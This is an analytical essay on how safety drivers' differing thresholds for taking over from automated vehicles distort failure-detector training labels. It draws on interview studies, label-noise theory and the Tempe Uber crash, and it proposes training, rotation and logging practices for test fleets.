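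Interviews help explain why people act before danger is clear. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta, a test version of its software for driving on ordinary streets. One said that when turning left through a gap in oncoming traffic, "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out" whether the car will accelerate in time. Another brakes before the car does about 80% of the time when traffic ahead slows quickly, despite being "pretty sure it would stop". In the threshold model, the first user is uncertain about R and faces a severe outcome if wrong. The second believes R is low but takes over anyway, which suggests a low θ.

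Nordhoff and De Winter accept that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done. They recruited through online Tesla communities, and 91% of the respondents were men. These owners could switch the system off whenever they liked, while a safety driver's job is to keep testing it. The interviews are good evidence that some drivers take over for certain reasons, but not of how common those reasons are among safety drivers.

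### Changes within one person

In the cruise-control drives, drivers' thresholds changed within minutes. In the 2018 model, drivers tolerated less risk just after they had activated the system. For an average driver, the estimated upper limit on acceptable risk was about 0.4σ higher after 90 seconds than after five seconds. In typical traffic, perceived risk is therefore about three times as likely to exceed the limit at five seconds as at 90 seconds. Safety drivers may be similarly wary just after handing control back to the car, so two takeovers a minute apart could reflect different thresholds.

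People can also change as they learn what a system does. Some novices in the tunnel experiment at first waited for the robot to stop, but later stepped in as soon as they saw continued difficulty. In a road study of cruise control reviewed by Varotto and colleagues, Pereira and colleagues found no significant learning over a single drive. In virtual reality, Ansar and Farooq found that people with earlier experience of taking control were less likely to be dangerously slow in doing so. Speed and willingness to act are easy to confuse in a log, because a driver who decides early but moves slowly may take over at the same moment as one who decides late but moves quickly.

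Fatigue could make takeovers more or less frequent. Several Tesla users told Nordhoff and De Winter that they switch FSD Beta off when tired, because supervising it takes more attention than they can give. A safety driver who has to keep supervising while tired may instead miss takeovers. In the threshold model, switching the system off when tired corresponds to a lower θ, while missed takeovers come mainly from poorer perception, represented by a larger σ.

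Drivers can also lose concentration during a long uneventful stretch without feeling tired. The tunnel experiment did not test how interventions changed with time spent supervising. The cruise-control study found that drivers became less likely to act the longer the system had been on, but they may have grown either less attentive or more at ease with it. The drives also lasted no more than 90 minutes. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) offers indirect evidence, since it studied conflicts between road users rather than takeovers. It found a stable behavioural threshold at a time-to-collision of about two seconds when it considered only interactions between road users, but a different value in the full data, where a related measure gave unstable thresholds. The researchers tentatively suggest that a threshold appears only when drivers have enough attention to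 make sense of the risk. If so, an inattentive safety driver may have no consistent threshold to estimate.

Growing trust should raise the threshold. Earlier research reviewed by Nordhoff and De Winter suggests that people use automation when they trust it more than their own ability, and switch it off when they trust it less. The patience of experienced participants in the tunnel experiment fits this, since they knew that the robot could often recover. But that experiment compared different people at one time rather than following anyone as their trust grew, and the cruise-control study did not measure trust.

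The available figures for professional test drivers are reaction times. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reviews studies of Californian test reports in which drivers took an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds to assume control after an alert. The cited studies predict that this time will lengthen as drivers become more comfortable with the car, but the prediction covers only takeovers that the system demanded.

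Knowing which software version the car is running can also change a person's threshold. One Tesla user tests every update on the same stretches of road and, if the car does something "really bad" a few times on one of them, stops using the system there until the next release. Others stop using a bad release almost entirely. A safety driver who has heard that a new version handles junctions badly may take over earlier at every junction, including those the car would have handled well. The update may also have changed the actual risk at those junctions, so a rise in takeovers after a release could come from the car, the driver or both.

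### Conditions that change the risk and conditions that change the threshold

Takeovers can become more frequent in some conditions without any driver's threshold changing. Heavy rain can blind sensors and lengthen braking distances, so drivers who take over more often in rain may be applying the same θ to scenes with a higher R. They may also be less tolerant in bad weather, or see less well themselves. Tesla users told Nordhoff and De Winter that bad weather was a reason for taking control, but interviews cannot separate these explanations. Varotto and colleagues did not include weather in their model.

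The same applies to traffic. Tesla users often take over in heavy or complex traffic, and earlier field tests found that drivers switch off cruise control when traffic is dense. The effect of cut-ins in the Munich study is strong evidence that drivers respond to what other vehicles are about to do, but a cut-in also raises the real risk. The researchers also had to assume that drivers correctly foresaw every cut-in up to three seconds ahead. Measuring a change in threshold would have required comparing light and heavy traffic at equal risk, but their model did not account for average traffic conditions.

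Takeovers on unfamiliar roads are harder to interpret. One Tesla user keeps FSD Beta "on a very short leash" in places where they have not tested it, though they admit it might cope. Another waits a few days in a new city before using it. These users act before they have any evidence that the car performs worse there, although it may well do so. A test fleet that expands into a new city could therefore record a burst of precautionary takeovers in its first weeks, and a detector trained on them might learn to associate the city's appearance with failure.

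Carrying passengers is the clearest case of a threshold changing while the risk stays the same, because the software drives no differently with them in the car. In interviews, several Tesla users said they avoid the system when their partner or children are with them. One did so to spare passengers the sudden corrections that supervising it requires. Safety drivers may react similarly when they carry an engineer or a visitor, but none were interviewed.

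People outside the car also affect when users take over. Some users take over when a driver behind seems impatient, and one said that most of their takeovers were meant to spare other drivers discomfort. Another user switched the system off near a woman walking her dog, mainly because a clumsy turn would have been embarrassing, though they thought a collision was unlikely. In a log, this takeover would look like a response to danger because a pedestrian was nearby.

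### Why a falling disengagement rate is hard to interpret

Companies and researchers often track disengagements per mile, a rate that tends to fall as a fleet accumulates experience. Zhao and colleagues argue that this rate does not measure safety, because it depends on the safety drivers as well as the car. As the car improves, drivers have less reason to expect trouble. They may pay less attention and miss a dangerous situation, or notice it and trust the car to resolve it. Both reduce takeovers without making the car safer.

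An example using the threshold model illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a car meets 100 dangerous scenes a month, each with R = 7, and its driver has θ = 5 and σ = 1. The driver takes over in 98 of them and misses two. Engineers then improve the car so that it meets only 80 such scenes a month, but the driver comes to trust it more and θ rises to 7. The driver now takes over in 40 and misses 40. Takeovers have fallen by 59%, although dangerous scenes have fallen by only 20%, and missed takeovers have increased 20-fold.

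These numbers are invented, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure how fast trust grows, but their argument does not depend on a particular rate. Any change in the supervisors will alter the trend, and the size of that change cannot be inferred from the trend alone. Zhao and colleagues conclude that anyone using disengagements as evidence of safety must assess together how the driving software is changing, how well the safety drivers supervise it, and how the car's separate safety systems respond to its failures.

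Their second objection would apply even if supervisors were perfectly consistent. Software updates can make a car worse, and a trend fitted to earlier versions won't show this until the new version starts to fail. In earlier work, they fitted statistical models to 51 months of disengagements reported by Waymo, a self-driving car company, and forecast the rate well. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests, but not for deciding whether the latest version is safe.

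The studies reviewed by Song and colleagues show that safety drivers' behaviour is hard to infer from fleet records. Humans started about half of Waymo's disengagements in a sample from 2014 to 2016, but only 25% of the disengagements in a later Californian sample. Safety drivers may have become more tolerant, or the cars may have become better at detecting their own problems. The two samples also cover different companies, and before 2018 some companies did not clearly report who had started a disengagement.

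Dixit and colleagues, one of the groups in that review, found that months with many automatic disengagements also had many manual ones, and interpreted this as a sign of drivers' trust in the cars. A simpler explanation is that both numbers rise when a fleet drives more miles. To separate trust from mileage, researchers would need each driver's takeover rate and some measure of the risk that driver faced.

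Employers may also influence the takeover rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that treating disengagements as a safety score gives companies an incentive to improve the score instead of the car. A company could do this by encouraging safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. Punishing drivers for missed takeovers would instead push them to take over sooner. None of the studies discussed here measured either pressure, so the effect on thresholds remains unknown.

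With robots, researchers can check why an intervention rate is falling by testing the robot without human help. In the mug-hanging study, the share of time under human control, counted from the first round onward, fell for all three operators over three rounds: from 16.1% to 11.8%, from 34.6% to 19.9% and from 16.4% to 14.7%. The robot might have improved, or the operators might have become more tolerant or learned to make corrections faster. In their main experiment, Ai and colleagues tested the robot on the same task without help, and it succeeded in 6 of 25 attempts before any corrections and in 23 of 25 after four rounds of corrections. Much of the decline therefore probably reflects a better robot. The researchers could let the robot fail because a dropped mug does little harm, but a test fleet cannot let its cars fail in traffic.

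## What differing thresholds do to the detector

Three imaginary drivers illustrate how different thresholds affect a detector. Each supervises the same car through 10,000 scenes. Risk R now follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a scene is a real failure if R is above 2. All three drivers perceive risk perfectly (σ = 0 in the threshold model), so they differ only in the level of risk at which they take over.

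| Driver | Threshold θ | Takeovers | Takeovers in real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.5 | 668 | 228 |
| Middle | 2.0 | 228 | 228 |
| Tolerant | 2.5 | 62 | 62 |
| Pooled | | 958 | 517 |

Each driver meets 228 real failures (all figures are rounded). The cautious driver catches them all, but also takes over in 440 scenes the car would have handled. The tolerant driver never takes over needlessly, but misses 165 failures. In the pooled log, 54% of takeovers are real failures, and the drivers catch 76% of the failures they meet.

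The three drivers' labels conflict only in scenes where R is between 1.5 and 2.5, which are about 6% of all scenes.

### The alarm follows the median driver

Suppose the detector has enough data to learn the chance of a takeover at every level of risk, and that chance alone decides who drives through which scene. If w_i is driver i's share of the miles, the detector's score is

s(R) = Σ w_i Φ((R − θ_i) / σ_i)

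As σ_i shrinks to zero, each driver's term becomes a jump from 0 to 1 at that driver's threshold. The score is then the share of miles driven by people who would take over at that risk. In the example, the score is 0 below 1.5, 1/3 between 1.5 and 2.0, 2/3 between 2.0 and 2.5, and 1 above 2.5. An alarm set at 0.5 sounds when R passes 2.0, the middle driver's threshold. With any number of drivers, the alarm sounds when R passes the mileage-weighted median of their thresholds.

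This works well in the example because the middle driver's threshold happens to be right. The median is also insensitive to extreme drivers. If the cautious driver's threshold were 0, they would take over in half of all scenes, but the alarm level would still be 2.0. Each driver's share of the miles matters more. If the cautious driver covers 80% of the miles, the score between 1.5 and 2.0 is 0.8, so the alarm level falls to 1.5 and only about a third of alarms are real failures.

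*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) contains a theorem that covers the first of these cases. The probability that a label is wrong can vary from example to example. If it is the same for both classes and always below one half, a cut-off of 0.5 separates the examples just as it would with correct labels. The theorem applies to the three-driver log, where a third of the labels in the disputed band are wrong. It no longer applies when the cautious driver covers 80% of the miles, because 80% of the labels between 1.5 and 2.0 are then wrong.

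The theorem applies only to the 0.5 cut-off, and safety engineers often want a lower one, as Kuhn did. For any other cut-off t, Menon and colleagues show that the equivalent on noisy labels is t + f(1 − 2t), where f is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Engineers who want an alarm whenever the chance of failure exceeds 20% would need a cut-off of 0.26 for scenes where 10% of labels are wrong, and 0.38 for scenes where 30% are. They would therefore have to know the error rate for each scene. In the three-driver example, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 moves the alarm level from 2.0 to 1.5, so the cut-off also determines which driver the detector imitates.

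### Class balancing lowers the alarm level

Because takeovers are rare, engineers often train on equal numbers of takeovers and non-takeovers, as Kuhn did. Balancing keeps every takeover and discards most of the other scenes.

In the three-driver log, 958 of the 30,000 scenes are takeovers, or 3.2%. Balancing keeps only 958 of the other 29,042, about one in 30. Between 1.5 and 2.0, the full log has one takeover for every two non-takeovers. The balanced data have about 15 takeovers for every non-takeover, so the score there rises from 0.33 to 0.94:

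| Risk R | Score, full log | Score, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Above 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

An alarm set at 0.5 now matches the most cautious driver's takeover threshold. In balanced data, a score of 0.5 means a takeover is only as likely as it is across all of the fleet's driving, which here is 3.2%. A cautious driver can therefore set the alarm level with very few miles. If that driver drove 2% of the miles and the other two split the rest evenly, the score between 1.5 and 2.0 would still be 0.56.

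Imperfect perception further lowers the risk level that triggers the alarm. If all three drivers have σ = 0.3, the alarm sounds at a risk of about 1.13, below every driver's threshold. About 13% of scenes then trigger it, although only 2.3% of scenes are real failures.

Kuhn's reading of the score as a probability of failure therefore holds for a test set in which half the sequences are failures, but not for ordinary driving. If one in every 1,000 ten-second stretches of ordinary driving ended in a disengagement, a score of 0.99 from a detector trained on balanced data would correspond to about a 9% probability of disengagement.

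Medical researchers have measured the same effect. In simulations with logistic regression, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that balancing did not improve AUROC and made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome. The overestimate grew as the outcome became rarer. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested other kinds of model on five public datasets. Discarding examples of the common class raised the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency from 0.052 to 0.186, while AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.839. On the most imbalanced dataset the gap grew from 0.008 to 0.395, but Liu traced most of that to the small size of the training set after balancing, about 50 examples. None of these datasets involved driving, but the same arithmetic applies there.

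Engineers can undo the distortion if they know the share k of non-takeovers they kept. A balanced score q corresponds to a probability of kq / (kq + 1 − q) in the full log. In the example, raising the cut-off on the uncorrected scores from 0.5 to 0.97 would have the same effect. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of balancing methods, cites a published correction for random resampling, but also simulations in which recalibration could not always repair the damage. Liu found that a formula of this kind fails for SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of the rare class, but refitting the SMOTE scores on separate data with the original proportions reduced the gap to 0.021.

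When the labels are takeovers, either repair recovers the chance of a takeover rather than of a failure. The detector goes back to raising alarms at the median driver's threshold, which may be wrong.

### An alarm level computed from interventions

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) calculates an alarm level from the moments when a human took control. Its driving controller consists of several neural networks, each of which outputs a steering angle and a speed. The controller's "doubt" measures how much these outputs differ, and is the square root of the sum of the squared variances in steering and speed. The software logged the doubt each time the human expert took over during training. The alarm level, τ, is the mean of the last quarter of that log. Earlier entries were excluded because the controller was then less trained and further from its final version.

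In a test of τ, a simulated car wove between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. The controller had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when the car started in a state with doubt below τ, and 7.5 when it started above τ. Both groups of starting positions came from the same limited range, so extremely dangerous starts alone do not explain the difference.

Kelly and colleagues also mapped which parts of the road counted as safe under τ for a controller trained on a real car with simulated obstacles. With a relatively small increase in τ, dangerous areas counted as safe, and a decrease had the opposite effect. The learned value was close to the best available across 40 obstacle layouts. This is good evidence that interventions can be used to set a useful alarm level, but because small changes in τ matter, the choice of expert matters too, and the study did not compare experts.

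Suppose doubt rises in step with risk, on the same scale, and each of the three drivers takes over the moment risk reaches their threshold. If the log contains 668 entries at 1.5, 228 at 2.0 and 62 at 2.5, its mean is 1.68, although the drivers covered equal distances and their average threshold is 2.0. The mean is lower because the most cautious driver intervenes more often and so contributes more entries. If only the last quarter is used and one person supervised the final sessions, τ would reflect that person's threshold alone.

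The expert's threshold also affects the doubt values. HG-DAgger records training examples only while the expert is in control, and doubt tends to be higher in situations with few examples because the networks' outputs differ more. A tolerant expert rarely takes over in moderately risky scenes, so few examples of them are recorded, and doubt may stay high there even if the controller handles them well.

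### Drivers who work different shifts

The errors so far affect only the alarm level. In the formula for s(R), each driver's chance of taking over rises or stays the same as risk increases. The weighted average of these chances does too, so a riskier scene never gets a lower score. Engineers can correct such a detector by changing a single number, if they can find out what it should be.

Menon and colleagues prove that if labels are most often wrong for borderline cases, and a further technical condition holds, the noisy labels rank examples in the same order as correct ones. With unlimited data, a detector that maximises AUROC on the noisy labels therefore also maximises it on the correct ones.

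Their experiments show that the limited size of real datasets matters. They trained models to tell handwritten sixes from sevens after flipping some of the labels, mostly on digits that were hard to tell apart. With 30% of labels flipped, a simple linear model still classified 94% of the test digits correctly, and an algorithm suited to this kind of noise got 96%. With 45% flipped, the figures fell to 69% and 81%. The experiments measured accuracy rather than ranking, and the noise was artificial.

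The argument about ranking also holds only if every driver is equally likely to encounter each kind of scene. Suppose the cautious driver works only nights and the tolerant one only days, with equal mileage. The car performs identically on both shifts, but takeovers are 11 times as frequent at night (668 against 62 per 10,000 scenes). A detector with a camera can tell night from day, so it will learn to assign higher risk to night scenes.

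The best predictor of a takeover now uses a risk threshold of 1.5 at night and 2.5 by day. It gives a night scene with R = 1.6 a score of 1 and a day scene with R = 2.4 a score of 0, although only the day scene is a real failure. No single alarm level can flag the day scene without also flagging the night scene.

The detector's AUROC against real failures is 0.81 when the two drivers work separate shifts, but would have been 0.98 if they had shared both shifts equally. Against takeovers, AUROC is higher with separate shifts, at 1 rather than 0.99, because the detector can identify the driver and predict exactly whether that person will take over. An engineer who tested only against takeovers would therefore choose the detector that is worse at detecting real failures.

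If each driver covered a fifth of the other's shift, AUROC against real failures would return to 0.98, because daytime failures would again score above the many harmless scenes. But an alarm set at 0.5 would still sound at 1.5 by night and at 2.5 by day. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still apply different standards at different times.

Even without the time of day as an input, the detector could use it as a proxy for the driver, because headlights and street lamps are visible in the images. A route, a city or a particular car could also serve as a proxy.

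*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) studied language datasets in which hired annotators wrote the examples, and found that models can recognise the writer. A model trained to identify the annotator from the text scored between 0.76 and 0.91 out of 1 on one dataset, but below 0.5 on another. Models performed better on every dataset when given each writer's identity, and they did not generalise to examples by annotators absent from training. Safety drivers don't create the traffic in front of them, so recordings of the road may reveal less about them. But the recordings do show routes and working hours, and may also show how a driver brakes and steers if the driver has already begun to act.

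### Missed takeovers and new software versions

When a driver misses a needed takeover and nothing happens, the recording counts as safe driving. In the three-driver log, the tolerant driver's 165 missed failures make up only 0.6% of the scenes without a takeover. But they all lie between 2.0 and 2.5, so a third of the labels in that range are wrong. If tolerant drivers covered most of the miles, an alarm at 0.5 on the full log would move to 2.5, and 73% of real failures would trigger no warning. Balancing hides this problem because it would keep only about five of the 165.

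Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* that missed corrections are worse for a robot's learning than needless ones. A needless correction still shows the robot a correct way to do the task, whereas a missed one can teach it that a failure was correct behaviour. This reasoning applies less well to failure detectors, because a detector learns only whether a scene counts as a failure, and a needless takeover also gives it a wrong label.

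Both kinds of error can change with each software version. Suppose drivers trust the car more after an update, as Zhao and colleagues warn, and all three thresholds rise by 0.5 while the risk of the scenes stays the same. Takeovers fall from 958 to 303, and an alarm trained on the full new log sounds at 2.5 instead of 2.0. If the drivers then rely on the alarm to know when to act, they will miss more failures, and the recordings of those failures will become examples of safe driving for the next version.

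A cautious alarm can also reinforce itself. If a detector trained on balanced data sounds at 1.5 and drivers always take over when it does, each driver will take over at least 668 times, so the tolerant driver's threshold of 2.5 no longer shows in the log. A new detector trained on that log will put the alarm no higher than 1.5, even without balancing, and all the drivers will seem to agree with that setting. These loops are deductions from the model, not observations of test fleets.

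Thresholds may not rise as the software improves. In the robot study by Wang and colleagues, 60 people watched an arm place coloured shapes into matching holes and corrected it when they saw fit. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of trials for half of the participants and in 75% for the other half. The researchers expected people to trust the better robot and miss more of its failures, but found the reverse:

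| Robot's success rate if left alone | Needed corrections missed | Successful trials corrected anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.3% | 2.0% |
| 75% | 2.8% | 9.8% |

The researchers suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and intervene at the first sign of trouble, but tolerate more from a poor one. If so, improving a car would lower its drivers' thresholds for taking over. But each participant saw only one level of competence, so the study didn't test how people respond as a robot improves. A robot that fails in a quarter of its trials also keeps its supervisor busy, so Zhao and colleagues' concern about attention applies more to a car that drives for hours without trouble.

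The purity of the "safe" class also depends on the robot. The table's rates imply that about 26% of the uncorrected trials were failures with the poor robot, compared with about 1% with the good one. The paper puts these shares at 4.1% and 7.1%, which doesn't fit its other figures.

### Experiments with labels from different people

Errors that depend on who did the labelling are called annotator-dependent label noise. Researchers have studied it with doctors, hired annotators and artificial labellers, but none of the experiments described here studied it with real takeovers.

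The closest comparison comes from intensive care. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues had 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital grade the same 60 cases from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). They trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 models on 2,600 cases from another database. On average, pairs of models agreed only slightly more than by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.255, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

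Some of the models seemed to differ in their threshold for discharge. Among patients who left intensive care alive, one model gave the fewest the grade that the researchers had matched to discharge, and they called it the "most reluctant" to discharge. Two others were the most willing. Drivers on different shifts could differ because they met different situations, but the consultants all graded the same cases, so differences between patients cannot explain this result. However, 60 cases are very few for a model with five grades, and small differences in labelling can change such a model a great deal, so part of the disagreement may come from the size of the training set.

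The researchers also found that models trained on the consultants' majority vote were consistently worse than the best available models. A majority vote is much like the median driver in the example, so this result is a reason not to assume that the median is right.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide labelling error into parts due to the difficulty of the example, the annotator's stable tendencies, and the same annotator's variation between occasions. They found evidence of all three in a dataset where several people judged how pairs of sentences relate. The stable tendencies correspond to differences in θ, and the variation between occasions corresponds mainly to σ.

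Other experiments used artificial labellers or simpler tasks. In *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021), the labellers were ten neural networks, three of which were made to give wrong answers. Even the other seven often made different mistakes on the same image. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (2019) estimated each annotator's errors separately, using handwritten digits and images of the heart. Its advantage over a majority vote was largest when the annotators were unskilled.

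Robot researchers have trained detectors on real takeovers but have not compared the operators who took over. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) used 333 takeovers by operators supervising a sandwich-making robot. Adding these labels to hand-marked mistakes raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.94 on 24 held-out attempts. The correct answers in that test also came from interventions, so, as the researchers point out, the test measured agreement with where the operator had intervened. The example of the two shifts shows that a detector can match interventions perfectly and still rank real failures badly.

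Wang and Zhou's published data could support a direct test. Every clip identifies the driver, so researchers could train separate detectors for different drivers and compare them on the same recordings, as Sylolypavan and colleagues did with the consultants. However, removing the planned manoeuvres and unclear cases leaves only about 17 takeovers per driver on average. The drivers also used 99 car models on different roads, so two drivers' detectors could differ because of the car or the route, even if the drivers had the same threshold.

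## Getting more consistent takeovers from safety drivers

A company can reduce the differences between its drivers by changing how it instructs, trains and schedules them. The simplest instruction, to wait until the car has clearly failed, would remove most precautionary takeovers from the log but would also cause crashes.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how little time safety drivers have to wait before taking over. A test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concludes that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice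 the pedestrian and begin to respond. A rule that made an attentive driver wait one more second would have used up a quarter to half of that time, and the car would have travelled 20 metres during that second.

Uber's software had such a delay. When it detected an emergency, it waited a second before responding, to reduce false alarms and let the driver take control. In Tempe it recognised the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay used up most of the remaining time. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

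In the threshold model, a driver who waits longer makes fewer needless takeovers but misses more necessary ones. The cautious driver in the first example takes over at a perceived risk of 3 out of 10. Persuading this driver to wait until 5 would cut takeovers in the harmless scene from 50% to 2%, but missed takeovers in the dangerous scene would rise from about one in 30,000 to one in 44. Persuading the tolerant driver to act at 5 instead of 7 would cut missed takeovers in the dangerous scene from 50% to 2%, but the driver would then take over needlessly in 2% of harmless scenes.

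A company should therefore get its tolerant drivers to take over earlier and leave its cautious drivers' behavior unchanged. In the fleet of three drivers, lowering the tolerant driver's threshold from 2.5 to 2.0 raises the share of failures caught from 76% to 100%, and the share of takeovers that respond to real failures from 54% to 61%. Engineers can sort out the cautious driver's needless takeovers in the log without putting anyone at risk.

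### Written criteria

Written criteria can set the latest point at which a driver should act in each common situation. Drivers cannot calculate a time-to-collision, so each criterion has to describe something they can see, such as the car still accelerating towards a stationary queue. Drivers must also be free to act earlier, because requiring them to wait would conflict with California's rules, which say they must be able to take control at any time.

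Published guidance mostly leaves the criteria for takeovers to each company. SAE's standard J3018 (2020) recommends that a manager explain the organisation's own testing and documentation rules to its drivers. AVSC wants drivers to know the system's limitations well enough to take control before a situation becomes unsafe, but gives no criteria for particular situations. In Britain, BSI's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling. Guide* (PAS 1884, 2021) covers the responsibilities, competencies and training of safety drivers. It is meant to standardise how they are selected, trained and monitored, which BSI considers critical to "a consistent level of safety". Consistent safety does not require consistent labels, since two drivers can both be safe while one takes over much more often.

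### Training on staged faults and shared clips

AVSC recommends training drivers on staged faults. On a closed course, instructors first let the driver experience the system's normal behaviour, then introduce situations it cannot handle and run it in a degraded state. High-risk scenarios can take place in a simulator, but AVSC rules out staged faults on public roads.

Staged faults help make takeovers more consistent because the instructor knows when the fault began and when it would have become too late to act. Suppose a car approaches a dummy at 50 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 12 metres to stop, so the driver must brake at least 0.9 seconds before the car would reach the dummy. A driver who brakes 2.5 seconds before has a margin of 1.6 seconds. Instructors can tell every driver their margin after each run and compare margins across the group. They should correct small margins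 but never penalise large ones. The session should also include runs in which the car handles the situation itself, or drivers will learn to take over every time.

Training can teach drivers when to act, but it cannot ensure that they are still watching months later. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies, some imitating pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The driver in the Tempe crash had completed this training and knew the route.

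SAE also recommends pairing novices with experienced testers to learn "the appropriate reactions in various situations". This should bring a novice's takeover threshold closer to the mentor's. But mentors also differ, so if each novice has only one, the fleet may split into groups with different thresholds. Changing mentors during training would reduce this risk.

Calibration clips are a cheaper way to compare drivers. Every driver watches the same recordings and presses a button when they would take over, much as participants in the tunnel experiment decided when to help the robot. Some clips should show scenes in which the car drove on, so that the outcome is known. Repeating a few clips helps to separate drivers with an unusual threshold from those who are inconsistent. The drivers can then discuss the scenes on which they disagreed most. Discussion could lead the whole group to settle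 on a poor threshold, so the instructor should reveal the known outcomes. Timing on a screen may differ from timing in a car because a clip involves no danger or sensation of movement.

AVSC cites no evidence that its training makes drivers agree on when to take over, and SAE and BSI mention none when introducing their guidance. The NTSB investigated a single crash and did not compare drivers' thresholds for taking over. A company could test the training itself by giving the clip sessions to half of its new drivers, then showing both halves new clips. The training would be successful if the trained drivers' takeover times varied less than the other drivers' and were no later on average.

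### Shifts and attention

Shift limits should make each driver's takeovers more consistent by reducing fatigue. AVSC suggests a 15-minute break every two hours as a baseline, adjusted for the complexity of the surroundings and the maturity of the system. It acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for safety drivers. Before the Tempe crash, Uber allowed ten hours of driving and up to four and a half hours without a break. It later limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two. Shorter shifts would probably not have prevented the crash, because the driver had been driving for only about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

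Inattention affects the labels even when nothing goes wrong. The Tempe driver looked down towards the phone for nearly 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On an earlier loop of the route, the driver looked down for 26.5 uninterrupted seconds on the road where the crash later happened. In training data from that loop, those seconds would have counted as driving that a person had watched and accepted.

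Engineers can use a driver-facing camera to identify such stretches and leave them out of the "safe" class. Uber's cars had these cameras, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. AVSC also recommends monitoring drivers, with either real-time warnings or periodic reviews of the recordings.

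### Rotating drivers

If one driver always works nights, a detector can mistake that driver's threshold for a property of the night. Rotation prevents this by giving different drivers the same routes, hours and software. Three drivers could cover three routes in three weeks as follows:

| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 |
| Week 2 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 | Driver 1 |
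| Week 3 | Driver 3 | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |

Each driver covers every route once and works every week, so an unusually hard route or a week of rain affects all three drivers' totals. Day and night shifts can rotate the same way, but in blocks of a week or more, because frequent changes would disturb drivers' sleep. Larger fleets have more than enough drivers and repeated trips to do this. Uber had 254 safety drivers in Tempe, and its cars had covered the route of the crash about 50,000 times.

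Releasing a new software version partway through a rotation can disrupt the schedule. If Uber had released one at the start of week 3, only Driver 3 would have tested it on Route A. The company should either complete a rotation on each version or run the old and new versions side by side.

AVSC recommends telling crews about software changes and known limitations at least once a day. Drivers need this information to stay safe, even though it can change how readily they take over. Giving all crews the same written briefing, and storing it with the recordings, would let engineers check for this effect later.

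### A second crew member and a discomfort button

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried a driver and a second person who used a laptop to monitor the car's path and note unexpected behaviour. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, partly to put more cars on the road, and replaced the laptop with a tablet. The NTSB found that this increased the demands on the driver and removed a safeguard. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person. AVSC recommends at least two crew members during early-stage testing.

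A lone driver can record little about a takeover. After each one, the tablet displayed two icons for ten seconds. "Critical" meant a potentially hazardous situation, and "Autonomy" meant a non-hazardous one, usually involving odd behaviour by the car. The distinction is useful, but the same driver decides both when to take over and which icon to choose, and a cautious driver may well choose "Critical" more often.

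A second crew member can record the reason for a takeover before hearing the driver's explanation, which provides two judgements of the same scene. The two are not fully independent, because the second person may have prompted the takeover by speaking up, so the log should include any spoken warning.

The crew could also press a button to mark discomfort without taking over. The car keeps driving, so the recording shows how it handled a scene that worried someone. In the threshold model, a button press has a lower threshold than a takeover, so presses help identify scenes that would otherwise look like uneventful driving.

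A driver might press the button when they should be braking, so drivers need a clear instruction to take over if in doubt and to mark the scene only after it has passed. The second crew member can press the button at any time. Uber's tablet let drivers tag unusual behaviour soon after it happened with one or two touches, but the NTSB pointed out that they had to look away from the road to do so. A button on the steering wheel would avoid this.

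### What the log should record

AVSC asks crews to document every unplanned intervention and its outcome, and SAE wants unexpected behaviour reported consistently enough for engineers to find the cause. Training a detector requires more detail:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Driver | A code for the person, with the time since their shift and last break began |
| Reason | The driver's reason and, separately, the second crew member's |
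| First input | The time and type of the first action on the pedals, wheel or off switch |
| Proposed action | The path and speed the system planned, before and after the takeover |
| Executed action | What the car actually did under human control |
| Outcome | Any contact or near miss, and the smallest gap to other road users |

The entry also needs the software version, the route and the direction of the driver's gaze. To fill in the proposed action, the system has to keep planning in the background after the driver takes control.

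All these signals must share an accurate clock. In the Tempe data, a slight communication delay made it unclear whether the car had started to slow before the driver took control. Drivers' memories also need to be checked against records. The Tempe driver told investigators about using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

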